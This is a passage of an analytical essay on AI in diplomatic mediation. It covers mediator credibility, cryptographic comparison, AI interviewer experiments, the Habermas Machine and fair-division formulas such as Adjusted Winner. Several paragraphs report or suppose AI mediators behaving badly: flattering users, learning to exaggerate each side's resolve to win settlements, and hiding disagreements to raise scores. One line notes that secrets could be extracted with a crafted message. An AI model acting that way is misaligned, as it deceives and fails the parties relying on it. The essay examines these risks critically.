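- **Both strong:** It proposes an equal split half the time. Otherwise it walks away and they fight.

If both states are honest, a strong state that is offered 0.5 has no reason to refuse, because its opponent may be strong too and fighting would also bring it 0.5 on average. A weak state that pretends to be strong risks a war with a strong opponent, in which it would get nothing, and this risk is just enough to keep it honest. War breaks out in 12.5 per cent of disputes.

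If the two states report their strength directly to each other, a strong state always knows when it faces a weak one and insists on 0.7. This makes bluffing more attractive to weak states. Talks between two strong states then have to fail more often to deter bluffing, and war breaks out in 20 per cent of disputes.

The mediator's rules require it to walk away from some pairs of strong states even though it knows that both would accept an equal split. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, does not find this credible for a mediator who wants to prevent conflict. A program that nobody could override might be more believable, since it could follow the rule without giving in to pity. But the two states could still resume talks on their own after the program quit, and weak states that expected this would have less to fear from pretending to be strong.

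The scheme is also fragile, which helps explain why the computer mediator in the experiment by Casella and colleagues did not make peace more frequent. A strong player is only just willing to accept half. If even a few weak players claim to be strong, an offer of half is more likely to mean that the opponent is weak, and a strong player does better by refusing it. Players who lied or refused lost little by doing so, but their choices caused many more conflicts.

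### Whether to believe a neutral mediator

A mediator with its own evidence must also persuade the parties that it is telling the truth. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied that Britain would not. The warning was accurate, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have wanted Argentina to believe it even if it had been false.

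Kydd argues that neutrality, which mediators often adopt to avoid this problem, does not solve it. A mediator who cares only about preventing war has a reason to tell each side that the other will fight, because a side that believes this is more likely to make concessions. A side can more easily believe advice to make concessions when it comes from a mediator who shares its preferences, because that mediator would say if the opponent were bluffing and advise the side to stand firm.

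Kydd's example is Russia's mediation in the 1999 Kosovo war. The Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade for talks with the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević. Russian officials warned Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. The warning was believable because Russia was known to sympathise with Serbia. But NATO had also been bombing for months, and Kydd acknowledges another account in which Russia no longer sided with Milošević and the threat of invasion mattered little.

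A company that advertises a neutral AI mediator may mean only that the software favours neither side's terms. If Kydd is right, governments should also ask whether it is biased towards reaching a deal. If developers reward a language model for every settlement it produces, it may learn to exaggerate each side's determination. Developers could reward accurate predictions instead, and governments could check the model's past warnings against what later happened. A government could also have the evidence examined by its own AI system, which it would have less reason to suspect of pushing for a deal.

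A mediator that favours one side is less able to collect secrets, because a government will not confide its limit to a program that might pass it to a rival. Hörner and colleagues' mediator accordingly has no bias and no information of its own, whereas Kydd's brings information that it did not get from the parties. It may therefore be hard for one program both to collect the parties' secrets and to supply outside information.

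### Two designs for a software go-between

Forethought's sketch of automated negotiation gives each party an AI delegate, which reads background documents and asks the party what it wants. The delegates, or the parties themselves, then speak confidentially with a neutral AI mediator, which looks for terms that everyone would like and proposes them without revealing what it has learned. Because the mediator can discuss many issues in ordinary language, it might discover that one side cares most about a border crossing and the other about the timing of a withdrawal, which it couldn't learn by comparing a single number from each side.

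Forethought attributes the remaining incentive to mislead the mediator to impossibility theorems, and notes that removing it would mean giving up many good deals. It hopes to ensure that lying rarely helps, helps only a little, or helps in ways a party can't easily predict. This is difficult to establish for a language model, whereas a mathematician may be able to prove that honesty is the best strategy under a fixed rule. A government with a copy of the model could test thousands of false stories in advance and use the one that worked best. The mediator would also hold both sides' secrets, which a hacker or dishonest operator might steal, or someone might extract with a cleverly worded message.

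Secure computation, a branch of cryptography, lets parties calculate something from their private inputs and learn only the answer, without collecting those inputs in one place. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao illustrated the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Two states could use the same method to learn whether the least one would accept is below the most the other would concede.

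In one common version, the comparison is written as a circuit of simple logical steps. A's computer replaces each possible 0 and 1 in the circuit with a random code and encrypts the table of results for every step. It sends B the encrypted circuit and the codes for A's number, which B cannot interpret. B gets the codes for its own number through a separate protocol that hides that number from A. At each step, B's computer can decrypt only one result, which is another code. B can read only the final answer, yes or no, and shares it with A. A could cheat by building a circuit that computes something else, so stronger versions add checks, such as requiring A to prepare many circuits and let B open some at random.

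Cryptography keeps the inputs secret, but the parties can still enter false ones, and the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem applies to encrypted procedures as much as to any others. The answer also reveals something about the other side's limit. If A enters a minimum of 0.7 and the answer is yes, A learns that B would concede at least 0.7. If the answer is no, A could try slightly lower numbers until it found B's limit. The parties can prevent this by agreeing to run the comparison only once, but then a no may mean either that no deal is possible or that somebody exaggerated.

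A yes answer also does not determine the terms. A more elaborate secure computation could run the whole mediation rule from the earlier example, including its random choices, so that no mediator would learn which state was weak. This works best when the parties already know what they are dividing and can express their limits as numbers. A language model could help them define the issues and limits, and cryptography could then protect the final figures. Under both designs, the parties still need proof that the machine is running the agreed program, and settling several issues by a formula gives them more opportunities to misreport.

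### Interviewing the parties

A party has to work out its own priorities before it can report them, and mediators often help by interviewing it privately before the talks begin. Mediators call this stage pre-mediation, and Bergen and Kraus (2026) built an AI system for it in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*. They cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34 per cent skipped substantive discussions before the first session in civil cases, and 61 per cent did so in family cases.

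The system used OpenAI's GPT-4o in four roles: talking with the user, predicting the user's preferences, checking each reply before the user saw it, and writing a report for a human mediator. In the first study, 38 students prepared for a dispute between roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the AI and 18 to professional mediators, for eight to ten minutes each.

Students' trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 out of 5 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the human mediators. Bergen and Kraus had told the AI not to mention that it was an AI unless a student asked, so these ratings may not show how much people would trust a mediator they knew was an AI. The AI predicted the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 against 0.95 for the human mediators. In diplomacy this accuracy could also be a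 risk, because a mediator might infer more about a government's limits than the government meant to disclose.

The AI was also too agreeable. It affirmed what the student said in 36.6 per cent of its messages, compared with 18.9 per cent for the human mediators. After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important on average (up 0.20 points), while those who talked to a person rated them as less important (down 0.36). An interviewer that makes people more attached to their demands could narrow the bargaining range before talks begin.

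In a second study with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus told the AI to challenge vague answers and to ask what would happen if the roommates saw things differently. The share of affirming messages fell to 16.8 per cent. The students became more confident about negotiating, but the rise in their trust was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because of the tougher questions or the small sample. The students did not go on to negotiate in either study, and they had much less reason than a government would to hide their real limits from the interviewer.

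## Drafting a text both sides can sign

Even after two governments learn that a deal is possible, they still need a text to sign. If either side writes it, the other will probably treat it as a list of demands, so mediators often write the text themselves.

### The single-text procedure

Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher’s Single Negotiating Text*, credits the method to Roger Fisher, co-author of the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*. It works as follows:

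1. The mediator asks each side what it needs and why, but does not ask for a proposal.
2. The mediator writes a rough draft and shows it to both sides without asking them to accept it.
3. Each side criticises the draft but does not edit it or offer a text of its own.
4. The mediator redrafts and asks for criticism again, until no further improvement seems possible. Only then does each side have to answer yes or no.

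A government can object to a mediator's clause without committing itself to anything. If it proposed a softer clause instead, the other side could treat that as a concession and ask for more. Objections also help the mediator learn which clauses matter most to each side. But a government can exaggerate its objections, just as it can exaggerate its reservation value. The mediator also has a lot of power over which of several acceptable texts comes to the final vote.

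President Jimmy Carter used the method at Camp David in September 1978, in talks between Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin. The talks began with an Egyptian proposal, which Sadat presented on 6 September. Carter later wrote that Begin treated it as an insurmountable obstacle. The three leaders met three times in two days, and the US State Department's *Draft Summary of Meetings* lists no negotiating session with all three after that. By 9 September, Israel's defence minister was worried that the joint sessions had made matters worse.

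Meanwhile, American experts were writing what Secretary of State Cyrus Vance called "draft formulations to bridge the differences" (quoted in the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit). On 10 September the Americans gave the Israelis a draft framework for peace. The Israelis presented their objections that night in a session that lasted until three in the morning, and the Americans changed some of the text. Carter went through the revised version with Sadat on 11 September. The Egyptians complained that it retreated from earlier American positions and did not refer clearly to Israeli withdrawal from Sinai, the Egyptian territory Israel had occupied since 1967. They handed over written comments on 12 September.

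The next day Carter departed from the strict procedure by spending almost eleven hours redrafting the text with one negotiator from each side, Aharon Barak of Israel and Osama el-Baz of Egypt. The text kept changing until 17 September, when the leaders signed two framework agreements, one on Sinai and one on a wider peace that included Palestinian self-rule.

The order of consultation may have contributed to Egypt's complaint, since the first American draft Sadat saw already contained changes for Israel. Drafting software could show both sides the same version at the same time. But Carter did much more than draft. When the Egyptian delegation was about to leave on 15 September, he persuaded Sadat to stay, and American officials told the Israelis they were ready to provide military equipment. Stein (2010) also gives much of the credit to American diplomats who had spent months narrowing the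 differences beforehand.

### A computer model at the Law of the Sea talks

Negotiators may also reject a good draft because they cannot tell what it would cost them. At the United Nations conference on the law of the sea, delegates from about 150 countries had settled 90 per cent of the contentious issues by 1978. They still disagreed about what companies should pay to mine metals such as copper and nickel from the deep seabed, and about how to fund the international body that would manage the mining. *The Role of Scientific and Technical Experts in Environmental Mediation* (Tohn, 1986) describes how a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) helped.

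The model calculated how profitable a typical mining project would be, using more than 150 estimates, such as the costs of exploration, transport and processing. Delegates could change a royalty or a cost assumption and see the effect on profits. Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the talks on these financial issues, had found that his group of experts could not proceed without agreed assumptions, and they chose the model to provide them.

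An American government programme had supported the model, which might have made other countries suspicious. But the MIT team had not built it for the conference, and had already revised it after criticism from mining companies and government scientists. Its first results also suited neither side. They put the return on a mining project at 18 per cent, which contradicted rich countries' claims that their companies could not afford the proposed fees and disappointed developing countries that had hoped for vast revenues.

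Koh urged the MIT team to explain the model at an informal seminar, which Quakers and Methodists hosted on neutral ground. Norway's delegate suggested testing his own proposal, and the team showed that under some conditions it would produce profits unacceptable to Norway itself. India's delegate then asked about his proposal, which reduced profits at least as much. Both delegates changed their proposals. After two years of meetings with the MIT team, many delegates understood the finances well enough to judge a compromise that Koh proposed, and its main elements survived debate in 1979 and 1980. The United States later refused to sign the convention, but not because of its financial terms.

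In *The computer as mediator*, James Sebenius (1982) studied this case and three others and concluded that a credible model can let negotiators abandon a position without appearing to give in to an opponent. He also warned that models may be irrelevant when basic values or ideologies clash. Negotiators can use a model to estimate what a royalty would cost, but Israel and Egypt could not use one to settle who should govern Jerusalem.

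Delegates could question the MIT model's assumptions one by one, which they could not do with a language model. Mediators could therefore limit the language model to writing the clauses, and use a simpler model that both sides have agreed on to calculate what the figures in them would cost.

### The Habermas Machine

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, a system that automates much of the single-text procedure. They tested it on groups of people in Britain who disagreed about political questions. Each member of a group first wrote an opinion. A language model used these opinions to write several statements that the whole group might endorse. A second model predicted how each member would rank the statements, and the system combined the predicted rankings like votes to select a winner. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system wrote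 and ranked revised versions.

The study involved 5,734 participants. Group members preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and outside judges rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and fairer. Members' views also tended to converge after the discussion. Hale, Kim and colleagues cite the study in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* as evidence that AI can outperform human mediators at finding common ground. But the machine's lead was modest, and the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals.

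The ranking step would need to change for a treaty between two states, because either state can veto a text, whereas an election among many citizens can produce a winner that some of them dislike. A system for states might instead score each draft by the rating of whichever side likes it less, then choose the draft with the highest score. The participants also had little reason to misrepresent their opinions, because the final statement did not bind them.

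### Experiments with angry parties

Later researchers tested AI mediators in disputes, where each side wants something from the other and may be angry about the past. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) recruited 164 people to play an online seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey. An AI system played the buyer, who wanted a refund, and each side had posted a negative review of the other. An AI mediated for 55 of the sellers, a human novice recruited online mediated for 50, and the other 59 had no mediator.

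Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues by importance. The buyer always put 57 points on a full refund and 14 on keeping its review online. On average, the sellers put 38.9 points on avoiding a refund and 30.3 on getting that review removed. On these two issues alone, a partial refund with the review left online gives the buyer 42.5 points and the average seller about 19.5. Both do better if the buyer gets a full refund in exchange for removing the review, which gives the buyer 57 points and the average seller 30.3.

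Mediators could step in after every message from the buyer or seller. The AI mediators suggested a trade-off on 38 per cent of these occasions, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. After the AI stepped in, negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not fall significantly with human mediators or without a mediator. These scores are rough, because a language model produced them. They agreed moderately well with human ratings of anger but not of fear.

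The evidence that the AI produced better deals is weaker. When the two sides had different priorities, they tended to earn more points in total with an AI mediator than with a human one, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Talks failed in 47 per cent of disputes with an AI mediator, 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

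Both kinds of mediator could also see how many points each side had given each issue, which makes a good trade much easier to find than in diplomacy, where governments hide their priorities. The comparison with novices doesn't show how the AI would do against a professional. The same limit applies to the earlier work by Hale and colleagues, in which 71 of 106 observers preferred an AI's intervention to a novice's. Those observers were only reading transcripts and had nothing at stake.

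### Groups and cultures

Many negotiations have more than two parties. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested AI mediators in such talks, using six training cases from Harvard Law School with language models playing all the parties. Another language model scored how far the parties agreed at each point. One mediator had only simple instructions, while the other first looked for problems such as misunderstandings and anger, then chose a strategy to deal with them. The table gives the average rise in agreement from the start to the end of the talks, in percentage points.

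| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Simple mediator | Mediator that looked for problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to cooperate | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoided difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No particular style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competed | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The more elaborate mediator added about four points when the parties cooperated or competed, but when the parties avoided difficult topics, agreement rose less with either mediator than without one. The mediators may have disrupted talks that were going well, or they may have exposed real disagreements that the parties would otherwise have ignored. Exposing those disagreements could be useful even though it lowers the score.

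Liu and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how skilful an intervention was and whether agreement rose immediately afterwards. They suggest that stubborn parties sometimes reject good advice, and that good mediators sometimes have to bring a disagreement into the open. If developers train a mediator to raise agreement scores quickly, it may learn to leave disagreements hidden.

Mediators also need to know when to speak. *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 158 artificial conversations between people from different countries whose values clashed. Each model had to identify the turn at which a mediator should step in. The models were right in 11 to 36 per cent of cases, compared with about 17 per cent for random guessing. Most tended to pick an early turn whatever the conversation contained.

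These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. Training on similar conversations raised the accuracy of three small models to more than 90 per cent, although this does not show that they could judge timing in a real dispute. Lee and colleagues caution that a person who expresses acceptance may only be trying to save face. Their conversations were all in English, so they did not test the advantage a fluent speaker has over someone negotiating in a second language.

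### From experiments to governments

Leaders have to defend an agreement at home, unlike the sellers in the jersey experiment, who could lose a bonus of up to three dollars but answered to nobody else. At Camp David, Israel's promise to remove its settlers from Sinai depended on a vote in its parliament, the Knesset, as Carter acknowledged in a letter published by the American Presidency Project. A drafting program could compare each version of a text with the public statements of legislators and allies whose support a leader needs, though those statements may also be bluffs.

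The buyer and seller also chose from a short list of options, such as a full refund, a partial refund or none, which left little room for them to understand a deal differently. Governments can agree to the same text and mean different things by it, especially when it exists in several languages. The English version of UN Security Council Resolution 242, which followed the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, calls on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French version can be read as "from *the* territories", which suggests all of them. A language model could compare the versions of a draft and point out such differences, but lawyers who know both languages would have to decide whether they matter.

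Public consultation in Sudan is the closest field case so far. The peacebuilding organisation Build Up runs Mersal, a platform that people can use through a WhatsApp chatbot even where internet connections are poor. In spring 2026, Build Up asked Sudanese people what messages they wanted to send to an international ministerial meeting in Berlin about their country's war. Participants used Pol.is, which lets people submit short statements and vote on those of others. It then groups people who vote similarly, which shows where the groups agree and disagree.

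According to Build Up's *Mersal Consultation Report* (2026), 1,640 people contributed 863 statements and cast more than 61,000 votes in just over two weeks. Build Up ran the consultation in coordination with the offices of the UN and EU envoys. About 44 per cent of participants were inside Sudan. All participants were volunteers with access to a phone, so they did not represent the whole population. On average, each person voted on about 37 statements and each statement received about 71 votes, so the result for any one statement may rest on few people. An earlier consultation, for the Sudanese civilian coalition Tagadom, reached more than 6,500 people, according to the University of Birmingham's *A new kind of peacemaker*.

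A mediator could use such results to choose topics for a first draft, or to find wording that people with different politics already accept. Leaders could also see which concessions the public might tolerate, which would help with the problem of constituencies. But the participants were not bargaining on behalf of the armed forces fighting the war. Military commanders can reject a text that most civilians support, and a consultation does not reveal what they would accept.

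### Signs of a bad draft

Vague wording on the point where the parties disagree is a warning sign that they have not settled it. Participants from both sides at Camp David later said they had deliberately used "constructive ambiguity", according to the Center for Israel Education. For example, they used the word "modalities" for future arrangements they could not define. The peace between Egypt and Israel lasted, but Quandt (2016), who had been on the American team, wrote that the plan for Palestinian self-rule in the West Bank and Gaza remained "a dead letter". The plan's wording was one problem, and the Palestinians' absence from the talks was another.

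Mediators can look for hidden disagreement by asking each side separately how a clause would apply in a specific case. At Camp David, Begin promised to stop building settlements for a time, but Carter and Barak later disagreed about how long the promise was meant to last. Quandt acknowledged that no written record supported Carter's view, while Carter said he had recorded the promise in his diary. If the Americans had asked both sides whether Israel could approve a new settlement four months later, they might have found the disagreement before the signing. A language model could write many such questions for every clause, and the mediator could compare the two sides' answers.

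The answers may make an agreement harder to reach, because a leader may be able to sign a vague promise but not a clear one. Sometimes it is better to leave an issue out and record the disagreement openly, as Egypt and Israel did with Jerusalem. In the Jewish Virtual Library's *Letters Accompanying the Documents Agreed at the Camp David Meeting*, Begin and Sadat each set out his position on the city, so neither could later claim that the other had agreed to his view. But if a clause imposes a duty that someone must verify, both sides need to agree on what would count as a breach.

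When talks go unusually smoothly, the parties may be avoiding the hardest topic. To catch this, a mediator can list the issues each side raised at the start and check that the draft settles or openly postpones each one. It can also record whose objections led to each change. If nearly all the changes favour one side, the other may reject the final text even though it never objected strongly to any single revision.

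## Dividing the disputed issues by formula

The sides in a dispute can agree in advance to divide the issues by formula, rather than leave the division to the judgement of whoever drafts the settlement. Each side states how much it cares about each issue, and the formula calculates who gets what. The best-known formula for two parties is Adjusted Winner, which the political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor designed in the 1990s. Their patent, *Computer-based method for the fair division of ownership of goods* (1999), covers a software version.

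### How Adjusted Winner works

According to New York University's *Adjusted Winner*, the procedure has three steps:

1. Each side privately spreads 100 points over the issues to show how much it wants to get its way on each.
2. Each issue goes to the side that gave it more points. A tied issue goes to whichever side is behind.
3. The side that is ahead hands over issues, or parts of them, until both have the same total, counted in their own points. It starts with the issue where the ratio of its points to the other side's is smallest.

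Suppose states A and B disagree about a group of islands, fishing rights and access to a port.

| Issue | A's points | B's points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 50 | 40 | 5/9 to A, 4/9 to B |
| Fishing | 30 | 20 | A |
| Port access | 20 | 40 | B |

A first wins the islands and the fishing, worth 80 points to A, and B wins the port, worth 40 points to B. A gave the islands 1.25 times as many points as B did, and the fishing 1.5 times as many. A therefore gives up part of the islands first, because it loses fewer points there for each point B gains. If A keeps a fraction x of the islands, the scores are equal when 30 + 50x = 40 + 40(1 − x), so x is 5/9 and each side scores 57.8 points.

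If both sides report honestly, they get equal scores of at least 50, so neither would rather have the other's share. The result is also efficient, meaning that no other division would be better for one side without being worse for the other. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) proves that no other procedure always gives equal scores and an efficient result while splitting at most one issue. The formula also makes the lower of the two scores as high as possible, which is a sensible aim when either state can veto the deal. Splitting every issue in half would give A and B only 50 points each. The formula gives each of them 7.8 more only because their priorities differ, and two states with identical priorities would gain nothing from it.

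### What a lie can gain

Adjusted Winner shares the general problem of getting parties to report truthfully. Suppose B learns A's points and reports 49 for the islands, 29 for fishing and 22 for the port. B still wins the port, but because it reported a low value for it, the formula compensates B with more of the islands, giving it 58.6 per cent of them. Both sides appear to score 50.7, but B's share is worth 63.4 by its true values.

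B's lie makes the scores unequal, but A still has some protection. Aziz and colleagues show that an honest side always gets at least 50 of its own points, whatever the other side reports, so B could not raise its own score above 64 in this case. The division is still efficient here, but other lies could give an issue to the side that values it less and leave both sides worse off.

B's trick requires accurate intelligence. If A had instead given 45 points to the islands, 30 to fishing and 25 to the port, the same false report would have lost B the port. B would have received all the islands and about a tenth of the fishing, worth 42.0 points to it, compared with 56.5 if it had been honest. Brams makes this argument in his chapter of Sisk's *New Approaches to International Negotiation and Mediation* (1999), and concludes that honesty is usually the safer policy unless one side has a spy in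 the other's camp. This exception is a large one for rival governments, which often spy on each other.

For such cases he recommends a second method, Proportional Allocation, which gives each side a share of every issue in proportion to the points it placed on that issue. A would get 5/9 of the islands, 3/5 of the fishing and 1/3 of the port, and both sides would score 52.4. B's false report would now lower its score to 50.6, and even its best lie would gain it less than 0.03 points. But each side would score 5.4 points less than under Adjusted Winner with honest reports, and the two states would have to share all three issues.

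Both sides might also know each other's priorities and lie. Aziz and colleagues find that there may then be no pair of reports where neither side can gain by changing its own. There are always pairs that come very close to this, in which one side reports honestly and the other reports almost the same numbers. If B nearly copies A in the example, B gets almost 64 and A about 50. If A nearly copies B, A gets almost 67.5 and B about 50.

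### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a different formula in 1950. It picks the settlement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measured from what each would get if the talks failed. If failure is worth nothing to either side, the formula maximises (30 + 50x)(80 − 40x), which gives A 70 per cent of the islands and scores of 65 for A and 52 for B.

The scores differ because Adjusted Winner treats one of A's points as equal to one of B's, and Nash's formula does not. Each side must therefore have exactly 100 points in Adjusted Winner. Under Nash's formula, doubling all of A's numbers would leave the division unchanged.

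Nash measured each side's gains against what it would get if the talks failed, because a state with a good alternative can refuse a poor deal. If failure were worth 40 points to A and 20 to B, A's share of the islands would rise to 85 per cent. Adjusted Winner would still give A 5/9, since it depends only on how much each side values the issues, not on what would happen without an agreement. It can therefore produce a result outside the bargaining range. If A could secure 60 points by fighting, it would reject the 57.8 it gets under Adjusted Winner, even though a division worth 65 to A and 52 to B might suit both. But Nash's formula requires each side to report its reservation value, and each can gain by exaggerating it.

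### Camp David and the Spratly Islands

Researchers have applied Adjusted Winner to past negotiations to see whether it would have produced similar agreements. The table shows the points that Brams and Taylor assigned to the 1978 Camp David talks, as they appear in a Florida International University mathematics exercise, *MGF 1107/ Classroom examples/ Chapter 13*.

| Issue | Israel's points | Egypt's points | Formula's result |
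|---|---|---|---|
| Sinai | 35 | 55 | 5/6 to Egypt, 1/6 to Israel |
| Diplomatic recognition of Israel | 10 | 5 | Israel |
| West Bank and Gaza | 20 | 10 | Israel |
| Linking the deal to Palestinian autonomy | 10 | 5 | Israel |
| Israeli recognition of Palestinian rights | 5 | 20 | Egypt |
| Jerusalem | 20 | 5 | Israel |

Each side scores about 66 points. Brams and Togman (1996) found in *Camp David* that the actual agreement was close to the formula's result. Egypt recovered all of Sinai but accepted limits on its forces there, and one could count those limits as the sixth of Sinai that the formula gives Israel.

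This match is weak evidence for the formula, because researchers, not the governments, chose the points, and they did so after they knew how the talks had ended. Brams and Togman relied on reports and participants' memoirs. Brams describes a similar exercise on the 1977 Panama Canal treaty, in which people playing the American negotiators supplied the points for both countries.

According to Pacific Standard, Brams also used Camp David to show how a side could hurt itself by lying about its priorities. In his example, Israel expects Egypt to win Sinai, so it moves 15 of its points from Sinai to Palestinian rights. This ties it with Egypt on Palestinian rights, and the formula splits that issue instead of Sinai. By the points in the table, Israel's true score falls from 65.8 to 61.9, because it receives 3/8 of an issue it hardly cares about rather than a sixth of Sinai.

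In 1997 Denoon and Brams proposed using the formula to settle an ongoing dispute over the Spratly Islands, more than 230 small islands and reefs in the South China Sea. China would first divide five zones with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which would bargain as a single party. The four ASEAN members with claims (Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei) would then divide ASEAN's share. Taiwan, which also claims the islands, had no points of its own.

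Denoon and Brams did not know what either side wanted most, so they proposed three possible goals for China and two for ASEAN, and turned each into a set of points. The table shows each side's score and which side would receive the southwestern zone, which has the most promising oil and gas.

| China's assumed goal | ASEAN wants cooperation and economic gain | ASEAN wants concentrated control |
|---|---|---|
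| Political cooperation | 80; zone to ASEAN | 75; zone to China |
| Military bases | 65; 7/8 of zone to China | 82.9; zone to China |
| Economic gain | 64.4; 8/9 of zone to China | 82.9; zone to China |

The scores, though high, measure how much each side would get of what it is assumed to want. Who gets the richest zone depends on which assumptions are right. Brams presents the scenarios as an illustration of the method rather than a forecast.

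Treating ASEAN as one party also avoids a mathematical problem, because with three parties sometimes no division is efficient, free of envy and equal in scores. Suppose three states each divide 100 points among three issues. The first state gives them 40, 50 and 10 points, the second 30, 40 and 30, and the third 30, 30 and 40. The only efficient division with equal scores gives the first issue to the first state, the second to the second and the third to the third, for 40 points each. But the first state would envy the second, because it values the second issue at 50 points.

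Brams wrote in 1999 that he knew of no practical scheme of this kind that anyone had applied to a two-party dispute over several issues. Aziz and colleagues later reported that people had used Adjusted Winner in divorce settlements, but that in political disputes they had used it only for analysis. There is no record of a state binding itself to the procedure.

States have accepted a simpler division rule in a treaty. Under Annex III of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company or state that applies to mine the deep seabed must divide its proposed area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value. The International Seabed Authority then chooses one part to reserve for itself or for developing countries. The applicant has a reason to divide the area fairly because it does not know which part it will keep. The rule applies only to applications for mining sites, not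 to rival claims to territory.

The engineer Stephen Salter suggested a similar rule for nuclear disarmament, described in Peace Magazine's *New Proposal Would Cut Through Arms Asymmetries*. Each superpower would assign every weapon in its own arsenal a percentage of the arsenal's total military value, and its rival would choose which weapons to remove. If a state gave its best missiles a low percentage, the rival could remove them and the loss would count as only a small reduction. Overstating their value would force the state to undervalue other weapons.

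### What the points leave out

Adjusted Winner adds up points on the assumption that the value of one issue doesn't depend on who wins another. If A's fishing boats need a harbour on the islands, the fishing rights are worth less than 30 points to A once B controls that harbour. One of the Spratly scenarios contradicts this assumption. In it, ASEAN bids for zones that would leave China with scattered holdings, which makes sense only if zones are worth more to China when they are adjacent. The parties can combine linked issues into one package before assigning points, but a large package may be harder to split.

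The formula also assumes that half of an issue is worth half its points. This is reasonable for oil revenue, and Brams suggests that China and ASEAN could share revenue from a divided zone in the formula's ratio. The assumption is much less reasonable for something a government regards as sacred or essential. According to the notes to the Camp David exercise, Egypt would have accepted no agreement without control of Sinai, yet the formula gives Egypt five-sixths of the issue's points for five-sixths of Sinai.

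Even writing the points down can be politically dangerous. Sadat could hardly have defended to other Arab governments a document that gave Jerusalem 5 points out of 100. Brams acknowledges that no Chinese leader wants to be known for negotiating away "Chinese territory".

States with strong legal claims have another reason to object, because the formula normally treats both sides as equal claimants. A state with a weak claim gains as soon as the other side agrees to put the issue on the list. CNA, an American research organisation, describes China as claiming "historic rights" to resources that belong to coastal states under the law of the sea. The coastal states would not want a formula to divide resources they already consider theirs. Brams allows for unequal entitlements. If A and B agreed that A deserved twice B's score, A would keep all the islands and the scores would be 80 and 40.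 But that ratio could be as hard to agree on as the islands themselves.

Unequal power creates a similar difficulty because a state that can take the islands may see no reason to accept equal scores. Brams argued that ASEAN should bargain early because China's power was likely to grow. By Powell's reasoning, that growth would also give China a reason to reopen the division later.

The list of issues may leave out people and benefits that decide whether a deal lasts. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Camp David II* (2000), the United States heavily underwrote the Camp David agreements, and the Palestinians took fifteen years to accept the self-rule offered there. The six issues did not include American support, and the Palestinians had no points to assign.

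Governments may also argue over which formula to use. In the example, A would prefer Nash's solution, which gives it 65 if failed talks are assumed to bring no gain. B would prefer Adjusted Winner, which gives it 57.8 instead of the 52 it would get under that solution. For the Spratlys, *Apportionment and Sequential Allocation* (2013) recommends another method, based on a rule for sharing seats in a legislature.

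### Using the formula to check a draft

Most of these objections are weaker if negotiators use the formula only to check a draft they have already written. Suppose a draft splits the islands, fishing and port equally between A and B. The formula shows that each side could gain 7.8 points if A took all the fishing, B took the port and A's share of the islands rose from a half to 5/9. Brams mentions a related idea from the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa, in which the parties first reach an acceptable deal and a third party then looks for changes that would benefit both. Either side can refuse the changes, and the parties can exclude a sacred issue.

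A language model could interview officials about their priorities and suggest points for them to correct, while ordinary software did the arithmetic. The officials could then change the points to see which parts of the result depend on them. If A's points changed from 50, 30 and 20 to 45, 30 and 25, A would still get the fishing and B would still get the port, while A's share of the islands would rise from 55.6 to 58.8 per cent. Negotiators could therefore trust the exchange of fishing for port access more than the exact division of the islands.

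The parties still have some reason to lie if they expect the mediator to press for the benchmark's result. The benefit of a benchmark may also be modest. Brams thought the formula would hardly have changed the outcome at Camp David but might have brought agreement a year or more sooner. Nobody has tested that estimate in talks where governments assigned their own points.

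## Letting software bargain on a state's behalf

Software that bargains on a state's behalf can make concessions itself, whereas software used for advice, drafting or calculation leaves every concession to officials. Some companies already let software make concessions in routine business. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) notes that Walmart began using a program from the firm Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. A retailer can survive a few bad contracts, but a government that gives a program similar freedom over a border or a ceasefire may not be able to undo the result.

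### What the mandate has to contain

Human diplomats also work from instructions, but they know a great deal that nobody writes down. An ambassador negotiating fishing quotas would not give away an island just because her instructions did not mention it. A language model may infer many such limits from its training, but a government cannot be sure which ones, so the mandate it gives the model has to cover at least five things.

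| Part of the mandate | What officials must decide | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | What the state wants, and how much of one aim it would give up for another | The program pursues whatever is easiest to count |
| Limits | The worst package the state would accept, and anything it would not trade at any price | The program accepts a deal that is worse than none |
| Permitted concessions | What the program may offer, and in return for what | It gives away something nobody thought to protect |
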